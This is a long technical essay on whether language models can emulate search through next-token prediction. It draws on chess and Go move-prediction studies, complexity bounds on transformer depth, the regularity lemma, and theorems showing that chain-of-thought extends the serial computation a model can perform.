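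Another player might know the XOR rule but choose carelessly. Suppose this player gives the winning move a value of 1 and every other move a value of 0, then applies the softmax rule with a temperature of 1/4. The winning move gets a weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, and each of the eleven mistakes gets a weight of 1. The player makes the winning move 83% of the time and each mistake 1.5% of the time. The player errs on about one move in six, but a predictor can compute every probability from the XOR rule, however many heaps there are.

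### Yudkowsky's argument about errors

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses errors to argue that predicting a person can take more ability than that person has. Yudkowsky imagines an observer who knows someone well enough to predict which errors that person will make. If the observer became an actress and played the person, she would make the same errors on purpose. Reproducing them accurately would not show that she was as error-prone as the person she played.

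According to the essay, people also spend hours or days on some of the text they publish, but GPT-4 has to predict each token "in 200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". In the essay's most extreme example, someone makes up a string of nonsense words, and a powerful mind assigns a 20% probability to the next one, "mongo".

The argument works best when the text gives the result of an easy computation before its input, as with one-way permutations. The essay's example is a hash (a kind of scrambled code) followed by the original message.

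But exact prediction doesn't always take more ability than the agent has. If the agent is deterministic and the predictor knows its program and full input, the predictor can run the program, as with the two-ply Nim player. Prediction is harder when the agent used information that the text doesn't contain, or when the predictor has less serial time than the agent had.

The argument is weaker for calibrated prediction. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 20% probability happen 20% of the time, which can take very little ability. If a chess player blunders on one move in ten, a predictor that gives a blunder a 10% probability in every position is calibrated without using any information about the board. Log loss, however, rewards a predictor for identifying the positions where the blunders will happen.

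Extra ability also can't make up for missing information. If the speaker of "mongo" had picked the word uniformly at random from a list of 1,000, no predictor could give it a better probability than 1/1,000 without more information, and anyone with the list could match that. A probability of 20% is possible only if the speaker's history and earlier words narrow down the choice. The essay doesn't say how much human error is predictable in this way.

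### Published replies

In a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the essay's claim that GPTs' training task is harder than "being an actual human", calling the comparison a type error. He argued that human brains also learn partly by predicting their inputs, and that perfectly predicting the activity of a retina's cells would be as hard as perfectly predicting internet text. A fair comparison therefore has to specify a level of performance for each task. Even then, Kulveit found it hard to say which task is harder, because people manage the human task but would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does.

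Yudkowsky said he had been responding to a narrower argument, that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He agreed that the broader claim, which compares the tasks in principle, assuming both are solved perfectly, is false, and said he had not meant to make it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes only the narrower point, and one reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay preferred it for that reason.

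Another commenter doubted that the narrower point matters much. A perfect predictor would have to factor huge numbers, but that gives no reason to expect real networks to come close. The limits on a single forward pass support this objection.

Both sides can therefore accept that prediction doesn't inherently limit a network to human ability. They disagree about how far above that level training will take a real network, and the argument alone can't settle that question.

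### Predicting human chess moves

Chess is a good setting for studying how to predict human errors because the whole position is visible, ratings measure each player's skill, and engines can grade every move. The ratings here are Elo ratings or close variants, in which a higher number means a stronger player. The average on the website Lichess is about 1,500.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, first tested whether a weakened engine plays like a weak human. They limited the engine Stockfish to search depths between 1 and 15 plies and measured how often it chose the human player's move. It matched 33% to 41% of the time, depending on the depth and the players' rating. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The deepest version was the best or nearly the best at predicting weak players, even though it played far better than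 they did. Human chess mistakes are therefore not simply the mistakes a good engine makes when it stops searching early.

They then trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. At test time, Maia does no search and outputs the most likely move. The tests left out the first ten plies and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. Each network's best accuracy was between about 51% and 53%, on players rated close to those in its training data. No version of Stockfish or of the neural engine Leela did better than 46% on these players.

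McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding Monte Carlo tree search to Maia made it less accurate at predicting human moves. The search repeatedly follows a promising line of play to a new position, scores that position with the network and updates the estimated values of the moves that led there. Ten of these rollouts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference.

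Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the result depends on how closely the search stays to human play. Their method balances the estimated value of each move against a penalty for departing from Maia's probabilities. They ran 50 rollouts with penalties of different strengths, and did the same in Go with a network trained on professional games. The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly.

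| Players | No search | Best penalty tested | Weakest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

With a suitable penalty, search improved accuracy in every case, but only by 0.2 points for the weakest chess players, compared with 1.1 points for players rated 1900. The best penalty was also weaker for the 1900-rated players. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. With the weakest penalty, search lowered accuracy for every group, which probably explains why search did harm in the earlier experiment.

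### Search and the strength of play

These percentages count only the model's most likely move, so they can fail to show how well a model reproduces mistakes. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in a position and the others make ten different mistakes. A model that always picks the best move matches the players' moves 60% of the time but never reproduces a mistake. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia networks can play better than the people they imitate when they mostly play their most likely moves, because individual mistakes average out.

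For strong players, the problem is the reverse. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million fast games. It predicts the next move, the outcome of the game and how long the player will think. Its search averages 50 rollouts and uses more in positions where the predicted thinking time is longer.

Adaptive search raised Allie's accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%. The improvement came at ratings of 2300 and above, and a fixed search, with the same number of rollouts in every position, predicted moves just as well. But search had a large effect on results in 7,483 games against people on Lichess. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie played at a strength of about 2136 without search and 2528 with adaptive search. Across all ratings, the average gap between Allie's strength and its opponents'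 was 127 points without search, 80 with fixed search and 49 with adaptive search.

A model can therefore predict moves almost equally well with and without search but play much worse without it. The version without search made blunders that strong players avoid. One such blunder can decide a game, but blunders may affect so few moves that they barely change average accuracy.

Better networks have since improved accuracy more than search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a searchless model that treats the 64 squares as tokens and also takes the previous seven positions as input. On the same test positions, it reached 57.1% with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. A version with 5 million parameters reached 55.4%. A better forward pass could evidently have provided most of what a small amount of search added to Allie's average accuracy.

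### The best players

The result is different at the very top. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities in each position, added Stockfish's score for each, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. He trained a second version on the same data without the scores, to separate the effect of search from that of extra training.

Stockfish's scores lowered log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without the scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Scores from Leela's search gave similar gains for players rated up to 3000. After full training, Carlson's model predicted 68.2% of moves by players above 3000, compared with 61.1% for Maia-3.

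Part of the gain might come from gaps in Maia-3's training. Its training data grouped all games above a rating of 2600 into a single band, which had no more weight than any 100-point band below it. A searchless network trained on many more elite games might do better. Carlson's second version is some evidence against this, but it could only adjust the probabilities of a fixed Maia-3.

The pattern was similar in Go. Search scores made almost no difference for strong amateurs, with changes of −0.12% and +0.04% in two groups. For professional games, search scores lowered log loss by 1.8% in 2014–15 and by 2.2% in 2025. The similar gains in the two periods suggest that the professionals were calculating and not just repeating moves learned from computers. Carlson had no engine scores for chess players below 2500, so his experiment doesn't show whether the scores would help at that level.

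### Did search help with the blunders?

Carlson's breakdown by type of move suggests that it did not. The scores helped to predict when strong players would avoid a mistake, lowering log loss by 41% when Maia-3's favourite move was a tactical mistake and the player found Stockfish's first choice instead. But they made predictions slightly worse when the player chose a move other than Stockfish's first choice, raising log loss by about 4% whether or not Maia-3's favourite was a mistake. Such moves made up about half of the sample.

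Many of those other moves were good, so the 4% doesn't measure blunders alone. Stockfish's search shows which move is best, but it doesn't model the player's search, and a player who misses the best move could go wrong in many ways.

Models without search also predict mistakes less accurately than good moves. Maia's accuracy fell as the quality of the human move fell, though it was still almost always better than Leela's. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, found the same pattern with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The network was more accurate than the original Maia for most qualities of move, but it was still worse at predicting bad moves than good ones. Players differ more in their bad moves than in their good ones, which are often obvious.

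Predicting that a player will blunder is easier than predicting which blunder they will make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to decide whether the next move would reduce the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, it was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given the ratings, the clock and an engine's score for the position. For positions that many players had reached, a larger network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered. Averaging over many people removes much of the noise in individual choices.

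Knowing who is playing improves predictions only slightly, although Yudkowsky's essay treats working out who is speaking as a large part of the difficulty of prediction. Carlson represented each player's style with 32 learned numbers, which lowered log loss by 0.4% for players rated above 2500 and by 1.1% for players rated 1000 to 2500. For a new player, these numbers began to help after about 60 moves. Skill is also hard to recognise quickly. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), a model based on short sequences of moves chose the correct skill group out of seven at most 31.7% of the time after 16 plies.

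### A search built to make human mistakes

Stockfish's scores don't test whether a search with human flaws would predict human errors. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues built such a search for 4-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. Van Opheusden's team found that stronger players planned more deeply.

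*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes a closely related model. It scores positions with a simple formula, repeatedly extends promising lines of play, and includes randomness in its choices. The original model also stops searching at random, so it combines several sources of error from the Nim examples. With the average stopping setting estimated from experienced players, the search extends its tree 636 times and looks about five moves ahead. For people new to a game, the paper proposes a simpler model with much shallower search.

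Even for this game, a neural network can be used to judge the search model. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* accepts that the search model describes people's decisions well, but trains networks on a very large set of human moves to estimate the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach given the randomness in people's choices. The gap between this ceiling and the search model's accuracy shows how much predictable behaviour the search model misses, but not how the network makes its predictions.

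### What a network knows when it plays badly

Yudkowsky's actress keeps her own skill while she plays someone less able. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, looked for something similar in Maia-2. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for the lowest-rated players but the best move for the highest-rated ones. For each position, they changed only the rating.

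They first checked whether the network still represents the important facts about the board when the rating is low. For each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and this typically varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings.

Next, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move, and made a separate version for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on internal states for the highest rating, the share at low ratings still rose to 80.0%. The internal state therefore contained most of the information needed for the better move while the network was predicting the blunder.

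A retrained layer improved play only for its own concept and usually did worse than the original layer on positions that involved other concepts. The concepts describe the current board, not lines of play, so the experiment doesn't show whether Maia-2 looks ahead for strong players and keeps the results when it predicts weak ones.

The experiment supports Yudkowsky's point that a good predictor of mistakes can contain knowledge that the person making them lacks, but it doesn't show that predicting the mistakes requires this knowledge. Maia-2 uses the same weights to predict players of all ratings, so it needs the knowledge for strong players anyway. The original Maia networks would allow a cleaner test, because the one for players rated 1100 was trained only on their games.

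## How close can a shallow network come when an exact match is out of reach?

The limits on a single forward pass concern perfect emulation on every input, so a shallow network may still be right on 99% of problems, or on every problem that anyone is likely to pose. For example, when the greedy pass runs in random order, accuracy rises quickly with depth. On a very long row of vertices, one round settles 86.7% of the vertices, two rounds settle 99.3%, and three settle 99.98%.

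How good this approximation is depends on whether we score individual vertices or the whole set. On a row of a thousand vertices, two rounds leave about seven unsettled. A network that stops there and guesses the rest predicts nearly every vertex correctly but can easily return the wrong set.

### Replacing depth with width or memory

A wide network can do several steps at once by looking up the result in a table. If every gate has two inputs, the output of a block of gates four levels deep depends on at most 16 bits. A table with 65,536 rows can replace the block, and a network can hold that table in one hidden layer with a unit for each row. Each extra level squares the number of rows, so a block five levels deep needs 4.3 billion rows and one six levels deep needs about 10¹⁹. Extra width can therefore shorten a long computation by a factor of only about four.

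According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a fixed-depth transformer would probably need more than polynomial width to solve problems outside TC0. They suggest that width may still matter more than depth for problems that need a lot of knowledge or split easily into parallel parts.

Memorised answers help when problems recur. Suppose a search receives a million different problems, and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank in order of frequency. A table of answers to the 1,000 most common problems then covers 52% of requests, a table of 10,000 covers 68%, and a table of 100,000 covers 84%. Each further 16 percentage points takes ten times as much memory. If problems almost never repeat, as with chess positions late in a game, the table is nearly useless.

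### The regularity lemma

When a problem is too deep for a network to solve and too varied for it to memorise, a shallow predictor can still agree with the search on everything that a limited test measures. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) proved this in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* for every bounded function, however hard it is to compute.

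Take a search that answers yes or no, and write these answers as +1 and −1. Let g(x) be the search's average answer to problem x over its own coin tosses. A test f gives each problem a number between −1 and 1. For any distribution over problems, any class of tests and any ε > 0, there is a predictor h, also with values between −1 and 1, such that every test f in the class satisfies

|E[f(x)g(x)] − E[f(x)h(x)]| ≤ ε,

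where E is the average over problems. The predictor combines at most 1/ε² tests from the class, and it answers "yes" with probability (1 + h(x))/2.

This covers a tester that sees a problem and an answer and must decide whether the answer came from the search. Let f(x) be +1 if the tester would accept only "yes" for problem x, −1 if it would accept only "no", and 0 if its decision doesn't depend on the answer. The tester's advantage is then half the gap between the two averages, so it is at most ε/2.

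### Building the predictor by repeated correction

The proof starts with the predictor h = 0, which assigns a probability of 1/2 to every problem. If some test f in the class has a gap larger than ε, the procedure adds εf to h, or subtracts it if the gap has the opposite sign. It then clips values above 1 to 1 and values below −1 to −1. It repeats these steps until no test in the class has a gap larger than ε.

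The process stops because each correction reduces the mean squared difference between g and h, which is at most 1 at the start. Without clipping, adding εf reduces it by

2ε E[f(g − h)] − ε² E[f²],

which is more than 2ε² − ε² = ε². A quantity that starts at 1 and can't go below zero allows at most 1/ε² such reductions. Trevisan and colleagues add a term for the clipped amounts and get the same limit. For ε = 0.1, the predictor needs at most 100 corrections, and for ε = 0.01 it needs at most 10,000.

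Suppose a problem consists of three random bits, each +1 or −1, and the search returns the majority. Each test reads one bit, and ε is 0.2. Every bit starts with a gap of 0.5. Adding 0.2 times the first bit reduces its gap to 0.3, and adding it again reduces the gap to 0.1. After two corrections for each bit, the sum is 0.4 times the total of the three bits. The predictor gives the majority answer a probability of 100% when all three bits agree and 70% when they split two to one. Each bit's remaining gap is 0.15, which is less than ε, so the predictor passes after six corrections, well below the limit of 25.

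If the search returns the parity of the three bits instead, no single bit is correlated with the answer. The predictor that always gives a probability of 1/2 then passes every test without corrections, although its output carries no information about the answer. Adding the product of all three bits to the class of tests gives a test with a gap of 1, and four corrections then raise the probability of the right answer to 90%.

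The corrections happen one after another, but the finished predictor can run all its tests at the same time because it is a weighted sum of them, clipped once at the end. If the tests are TC0 circuits of a given depth, the sum and the clipping add only a constant amount of depth, however long the search runs. The predictor is roughly 1/ε² times the size of one test.

The lemma guarantees that this predictor exists, but finding it can be very hard. Each correction requires a test with a large gap, and when the class contains all circuits up to some size, there may be no efficient way to find such a test.

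### How powerful the tests can be

A predictor that passes every test in the class can still be wrong about most individual problems, as it is with parity, but no test in the class can predict the search's output much better. Trevisan and colleagues proved that if the search is deterministic, every test's average error is at least half the predictor's, minus ε/2.

More powerful tests can distinguish the predictor from the function it imitates. For any size s, Trevisan and colleagues found a function that can be distinguished from every predictor of size s, with a gap of at least 0.9, by a test that computes the function itself. The size of this test is only polynomially larger than s. A general guarantee therefore has to let the predictor be larger than the tests.

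Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, avoid this limit by fixing the function first and choosing the size afterwards. For every yes-or-no function and a fixed ε, some predictor of polynomial size passes all tests up to a polynomially larger size. To see why, suppose we keep increasing the size of the predictor and the tests together. Each time the predictor fails a much larger test, we can build that test into it and reduce its squared error. This can happen only a limited number of times, so at some size the predictor must pass all the larger tests.

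That size may be enormous. *Supersimulators*, an earlier paper by Dwork and Tankala (2025), gives an upper bound of *n* to the power 10³⁰⁰ for inputs of *n* bits, an error of 1/10, and tests whose size is at most the 100th power of the predictor's. The theorem also doesn't limit the predictor's depth.

### Answers longer than one bit

Jetchev and Pietrzak (2013), in *How to Fake Auxiliary Input*, extended the lemma to answers of ℓ bits. They were working on cryptography, where an attacker may learn a few bits related to a secret, and a proof of security needs a way to fake those bits with little computation. For emulation, the secret corresponds to the problem and the leaked bits to the search's answer. Their predictor needs at most about 2^(3ℓ)/ε² times as much computation as a test. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, reduced the factor to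 about 2^ℓ/ε² and proved that no method that uses the tests only as black boxes can do much better.

The computation needed grows exponentially with ℓ, the length of the answer in bits. For example, if a test checks whether an answer is right, a predictor has to find right answers to pass it, and it can do so by checking all 2^ℓ possible answers in parallel. Six bits are enough to name one of 35 chess moves, so 2^ℓ is only 64. A greedy set on a thousand vertices takes a thousand bits, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answers are far too many to check. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) accordingly states its combined version of the two lemmas for answers whose length is at most proportional to log *n*.

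### Testers who can inspect the predictor

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to predictions about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years, in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. They imagine a medical board that receives patients' files with either real outcomes or outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities. The predictor passes if the board can't tell which it received. When the board sees only the files and outcomes, this is the guarantee of the regularity lemma.

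In stricter versions, the board also sees the predicted probability for each patient, asks the predictor about other patients, or reads its code. If the board sees only the predictions, a predictor of size about s/ε² is still enough to pass every test of size s. If it can ask *q* questions, the size of the constructed predictor rises to s × *q*^O(1/ε²), because each correction contains a test that queries the previous version of the predictor, and every question needs its own copy of that version.

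Tests that use the predictor's output also add depth, because each one has to wait for the previous version of the predictor to finish, so the corrections run in sequence. With ε = 0.1, the construction may stack 100 tests. Dwork and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of counting cliques, that passing tests that can query the predictor sometimes requires a predictor much more complex than the tests.

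They also warn that an incorrect model can pass. If half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient method can tell the groups apart, a model that gives every patient a 1/2 chance of survival passes. An efficient observer then can't tell from the data that every outcome was fixed in advance.

### What next-token training guarantees

The regularity lemma doesn't explain how training would find a good predictor. Cao and Vempala address this for recurrent networks with a similar correction argument. Suppose a tester that sees windows of *k* tokens has advantage α against a model. Weighting each possible continuation by e^(−α) if the tester would flag it as generated, and by 1 otherwise, lowers the model's log loss by at least α²/(4*k*) per token. A slightly larger recurrent network can make this correction, so if no such network can lower the loss by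 that much, no tester of the given size has an advantage of α.

The procedure trains networks of increasing size without searching for a tester. It trains one network to the lowest possible loss, does the same at the next size up, and stops when the improvement is less than ε²/(4*k*). Loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of sizes can be followed by a larger improvement. If the procedure picks its starting size at random from a range of ten times that many sizes, it has at least a 90% chance of needing only two sizes.

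The network's size is at most proportional to *k*²(ℓ + *k*)/ε⁴, where ℓ is now the size of the largest tester. For *k* = 10 and ε = 0.1, this expression equals a million times (ℓ + 10). The bound on the number of update steps is much larger. For two possible tokens, it is the tester's running time multiplied by (*k* 2^*k*)^O(*k*/ε²), a factor of about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ even if the hidden constant is 1. Unrolling a recurrent network gives a feed-forward network with one layer for each update step, so the same bound applies to the number of layers.

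Most of these steps come from going through every *k*-token continuation to calculate the corrected probability of the next token. A feed-forward network could process many continuations in parallel, but its width would then grow exponentially instead of its depth. Cao and Vempala suspect that exponential time is unavoidable for some distributions. If factoring is as hard on average as cryptographers assume, any polynomial-time left-to-right model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from their distribution of sentences about the prime factors of large numbers. A small tester can catch the model's mistakes by multiplying the factors.

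### A search result that looks like a coin toss

Suppose a text sometimes contains one bit returned by a deterministic search, and no shallow test can distinguish it from a random bit. The last bit of a long repeated squaring, with a new modulus each time, is a likely example.

A predictor that gives each value of the bit a probability of 1/2 passes the shallow tests. Its log loss on the bit is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, whereas a predictor that runs the search gives the right value a probability of 1 and has zero loss. If one token in a thousand is a search result and the first predictor is perfect on all the others, its average excess loss is 0.001 bits per token.

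As in the earlier parity example, the total variation distance is large even though this average is tiny. A text of 100,000 tokens contains 100 search results, and the predictor has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right, so the distance is almost 1.

Cao and Vempala give a bound that grows with the length of the window. If the excess loss is δ per token, in natural logarithms, a tester who sees *k* tokens at a time can have an average advantage of at most √(*k*δ/2). An excess of 0.001 bits is 0.00069 in natural logarithms, so the bound is 0.06 for windows of ten tokens and 0.59 for windows of a thousand. If the search results are evenly spaced, each window of a thousand tokens contains exactly one, and a tester who can run the search has an advantage of 0.5.

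The effect also depends on how the bit is used. If it determines whether a chess player avoids a losing move or whether a program deletes the right file, one error can outweigh thousands of correct tokens. This may be why search improved the play of the chess model Allie much more than its accuracy at predicting moves. If nothing depends on the bit and no reader can check it, the same excess loss may have no practical effect.

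### Would training close the gap?

If no network of a given depth and size can predict the bit better than chance, more training can't help. If some setting of the weights can predict it, finding that setting lowers the log loss, but partial progress lowers it only slightly. The table assumes that the network is right with the stated probability on every search result and assigns that same probability to its answer.

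| Probability of the right bit | Loss on that bit | Average saving per token of text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.993 | 0.000007 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.00019 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.00053 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.00092 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.001 |

When accuracy is near 50%, the reduction in loss grows with the square of the improvement in accuracy, so the first steps towards learning the search barely reduce the loss. A network with limited capacity may lower its loss more by learning names or common phrases. Lack of data is less likely to be the obstacle, since a trillion tokens of such text would contain a billion search results.

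For windows of ten tokens and ε = 0.1, Cao and Vempala's procedure stops when a larger network saves less than 0.00036 bits per token. It would continue if the larger network learned a search that saved 0.001 bits per token, but it could stop if search results made up only one token in 10,000.

Their theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss at each network size, which gradient descent may not do. A related result that Dwork and Tankala cite relies on the same assumption. It shows that networks that minimise squared loss pass tests that also take the prediction as input, except at a limited number of sizes.

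Developers can make training favor learning the search much more strongly by changing the data or the loss, but this doesn't add layers to the network. If one token in ten is a search result, guessing adds an average of 0.1 bits of loss per token, or a full bit if the loss counts only search results.

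## What changes when the model may write out its steps?

When a model writes a chain of thought, each token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the number of layers no longer limits the serial depth. In the greedy pass, for example, the model can write "accept" or "reject" for each vertex in turn, and each decision needs only a shallow check for accepted neighbours. For a thousand vertices, the model can make a thousand of these checks in sequence without needing more layers.

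### One written token per gate

Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer with a constant number of layers can evaluate any circuit of polynomial size by writing out a chain of about *T* tokens, where *T* is the number of gates in the circuit. Each number in the network needs a fixed number of bits, and the network's width grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

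The chain lists the gates' values in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. Each position in the text has a position encoding, a set of numbers that normally marks where a token stands. Li and colleagues also use it to store one gate's type and the locations of its two inputs. Writing a token then takes three operations:

1. Attention fetches the two input values, either from the problem or from the tokens already written.
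2. The small network at the current position applies the gate, which is AND, OR or NOT.
3. The model writes the result, and later forward passes can fetch it in the same way.

The earlier greedy pass simulated a circuit of three NOR gates. With *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, a chain for that circuit would be 0, 1, 0, and the last token would be the answer.

Constant-depth transformers that write out polynomially many tokens can therefore solve every problem in P, including P-complete ones such as the greedy pass. The theorem allows a different network for each input length, because each length has its own circuit.

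Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on three tasks that researchers believe to be serial: composing permutations of five objects, repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit given in the prompt. Some networks learned only the final answer, and others learned to write the intermediate results first. A third group had the intermediate results as training targets but never read them back in, so it had the same extra information as the second group without the extra serial depth.

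The networks that wrote out their steps did best on all three tasks, and their advantage was largest when they had few layers. On permutations, networks without a written chain were mostly right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from one to five. On repeated squaring, networks with a chain needed only one layer. The third group did worse than the second, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the advantage.

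The squaring result is weaker evidence about depth than it seems, because the task that the networks failed to learn without a chain of thought has a shallow solution. The modulus was a prime *p* below 1,000, so the powers of the starting number repeat every *p* − 1 places, and the shortcut available to anyone who knows the modulus's factors applies.

### Must the text be as long as the search?

A very short chain adds nothing to what one forward pass can do in principle. Suppose the vocabulary has two symbols and the chain has 20 tokens. There are about a million possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it. With a fixed vocabulary, if the chain's length is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input length, the number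 of possible chains is polynomial and the whole check stays in TC0. A chain for a P-complete search must therefore grow faster than that logarithm, unless TC0 equals P.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved much stronger bounds without relying on a conjecture, but for a simplified kind of attention. Each attention head reads only the single position with the highest score, so it can't average over the text. The chain's length must grow at least in proportion to *N* for such a transformer to find the parity of *N* bits, the middle digit of a product of two *N*-digit numbers, or the median of *N* numbers. The chain has to be about as long as the list of edges to decide whether a path joins two vertices of a directed graph. Known chains match all these bounds, apart from a logarithmic factor for multiplication.

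The parity proof shows that a short chain would leave some bits without any influence on the answer:

1. Fix a small share of the input bits so that they attract the attention heads whatever the other bits are. Each internal value of the network then depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits, where *c* doesn't grow with the input.
2. Fix the few further bits that determine each token of the chain. This takes at most *c* × *H* × *L* bits per token, for *H* heads in each of *L* layers.
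3. If the chain is short, many bits are still free, yet the chain and the answer can no longer change. But changing any one bit changes the parity, which is a contradiction.

The proof does not rule out chains much shorter than the input. For example, if step 1 leaves 900,000 of a million bits free and *c* × *H* × *L* is 1,000, the proof rules out only chains of fewer than 900 tokens.

The argument doesn't apply directly to the greedy pass, because fixing one edge can settle the answer. For example, if the first and last vertices share an edge, the pass always rejects the last one. Amiri and colleagues faced the same difficulty with paths in graphs and solved it by constructing graphs that compute parity. This should work for the greedy pass too, since its vertices can act as NOR gates, which can compute parity.

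These bounds concern worst cases. Ordinary attention can add up values from the whole text, so in principle it can find parity without a chain. But networks struggle to learn parity on long inputs, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention would allow short chains that networks can learn. In their experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers learned parity when the chain gave the running result after every bit, every second bit or about every third bit, but not when the results were further apart.

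### Several steps per token, and several chains at once

A wide network can do more than one gate's work for each token it writes. Li and colleagues proved that if the width may grow polynomially, a network that writes *T* tokens is as powerful as a circuit of *T* + 1 gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0. So for each token, the network can do as many steps of a search as fit into one forward pass.

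Suppose the network runs the greedy pass in rounds on the row of a thousand vertices in end-to-end order. By the earlier estimate, a hundred layers have room for twelve rounds, which settle 24 vertices. The network can then write whether it accepted the last of these and continue from there in the next forward pass. It needs about 42 passes for the whole row, compared with a thousand if it writes every decision.

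The row is a favourable case because each decision depends on only one earlier decision. In a dense graph, a later vertex can depend on any of the earlier decisions, so the model may have to write them all out, even if a single pass can settle many of them. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 could in principle encode 17 yes-or-no decisions, but its ordinary meaning would then be unrelated to them.

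When a search has independent branches, copies of the model can work on them in parallel. For a four-ply chess search with 35 legal moves, 35 copies can each analyse one first move, and a final chain can compare their scores. The total amount of text hardly changes, but the longest chain is about 35 times shorter. Hill climbing from many starting points can be split in the same way. Alpha–beta pruning is harder to split, but an emulator can usually leave it out.

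### Chains longer than any in training

Li and colleagues trained separate networks for each input length, so they did not test whether a network can learn from short chains and then write longer ones correctly. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, using an idealised model of training in which the learner sees all chains up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them. Earlier work had shown that the chosen transformer also works on longer texts if a simple language of counting and comparing can express the procedure.

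Kraus and colleagues proved that if the vocabulary is fixed and the position encodings are standard, every problem with a chain of this kind is in TC0. Under these conditions, writing out its steps does not let a model that has to generalise from short examples solve problems outside TC0. This is compatible with the theorem about circuits, which guarantees that a suitable network exists for each length, but not that training on short chains finds one that also works on long chains.

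Two operations cause the trouble. One is copying, because a model can lose its place in a long text that repeats the same few symbols. The other is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. To help with copying, Kraus and colleagues add signposts, unique tokens that label each location. To track changing values, they have the chain record every change with its old and new value. Suppose a location starts at 0 and the chain records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the current value is 1. The model can get this by counting the changes, without finding the last one.

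The idealised learner can simulate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) on inputs longer than those in training if it has both devices and a supply of signposts that grows with the problem. The chain's length is at most proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. A real model has a limited context window, so a finite set of signposts is enough.

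The greedy pass needs only the first device, because the vertices' names can serve as signposts and the pass never revises a decision. Local search can move the same vertex back and forth between groups, so its chain would also have to record changes.

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. On parity, a chain that relied on counting worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain failed. On permutations, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved the results further. Signposts also generally helped three open-weight language models that learned the format only from examples in the prompt.

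### When the training text leaves out the steps

If the training text includes a search's trace, next-token training trains the model on the search one small step at a time. Each token of the trace follows from the earlier ones by a shallow computation, and the log loss penalises an error at any step. The trace also contains the steps that led to the search's mistakes, so a model that learns to continue the trace can reproduce those mistakes too.

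Many texts give only the problem and the result. The model then has to predict the result directly after the problem, so the limits on unwritten computation apply. It can use written steps only if its developers change the training so that it writes its own tokens before it predicts the recorded result.

The model's probability for an answer *y* to a problem *x* is then an average over every chain *z* that it might have written:

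p(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z p(*z* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

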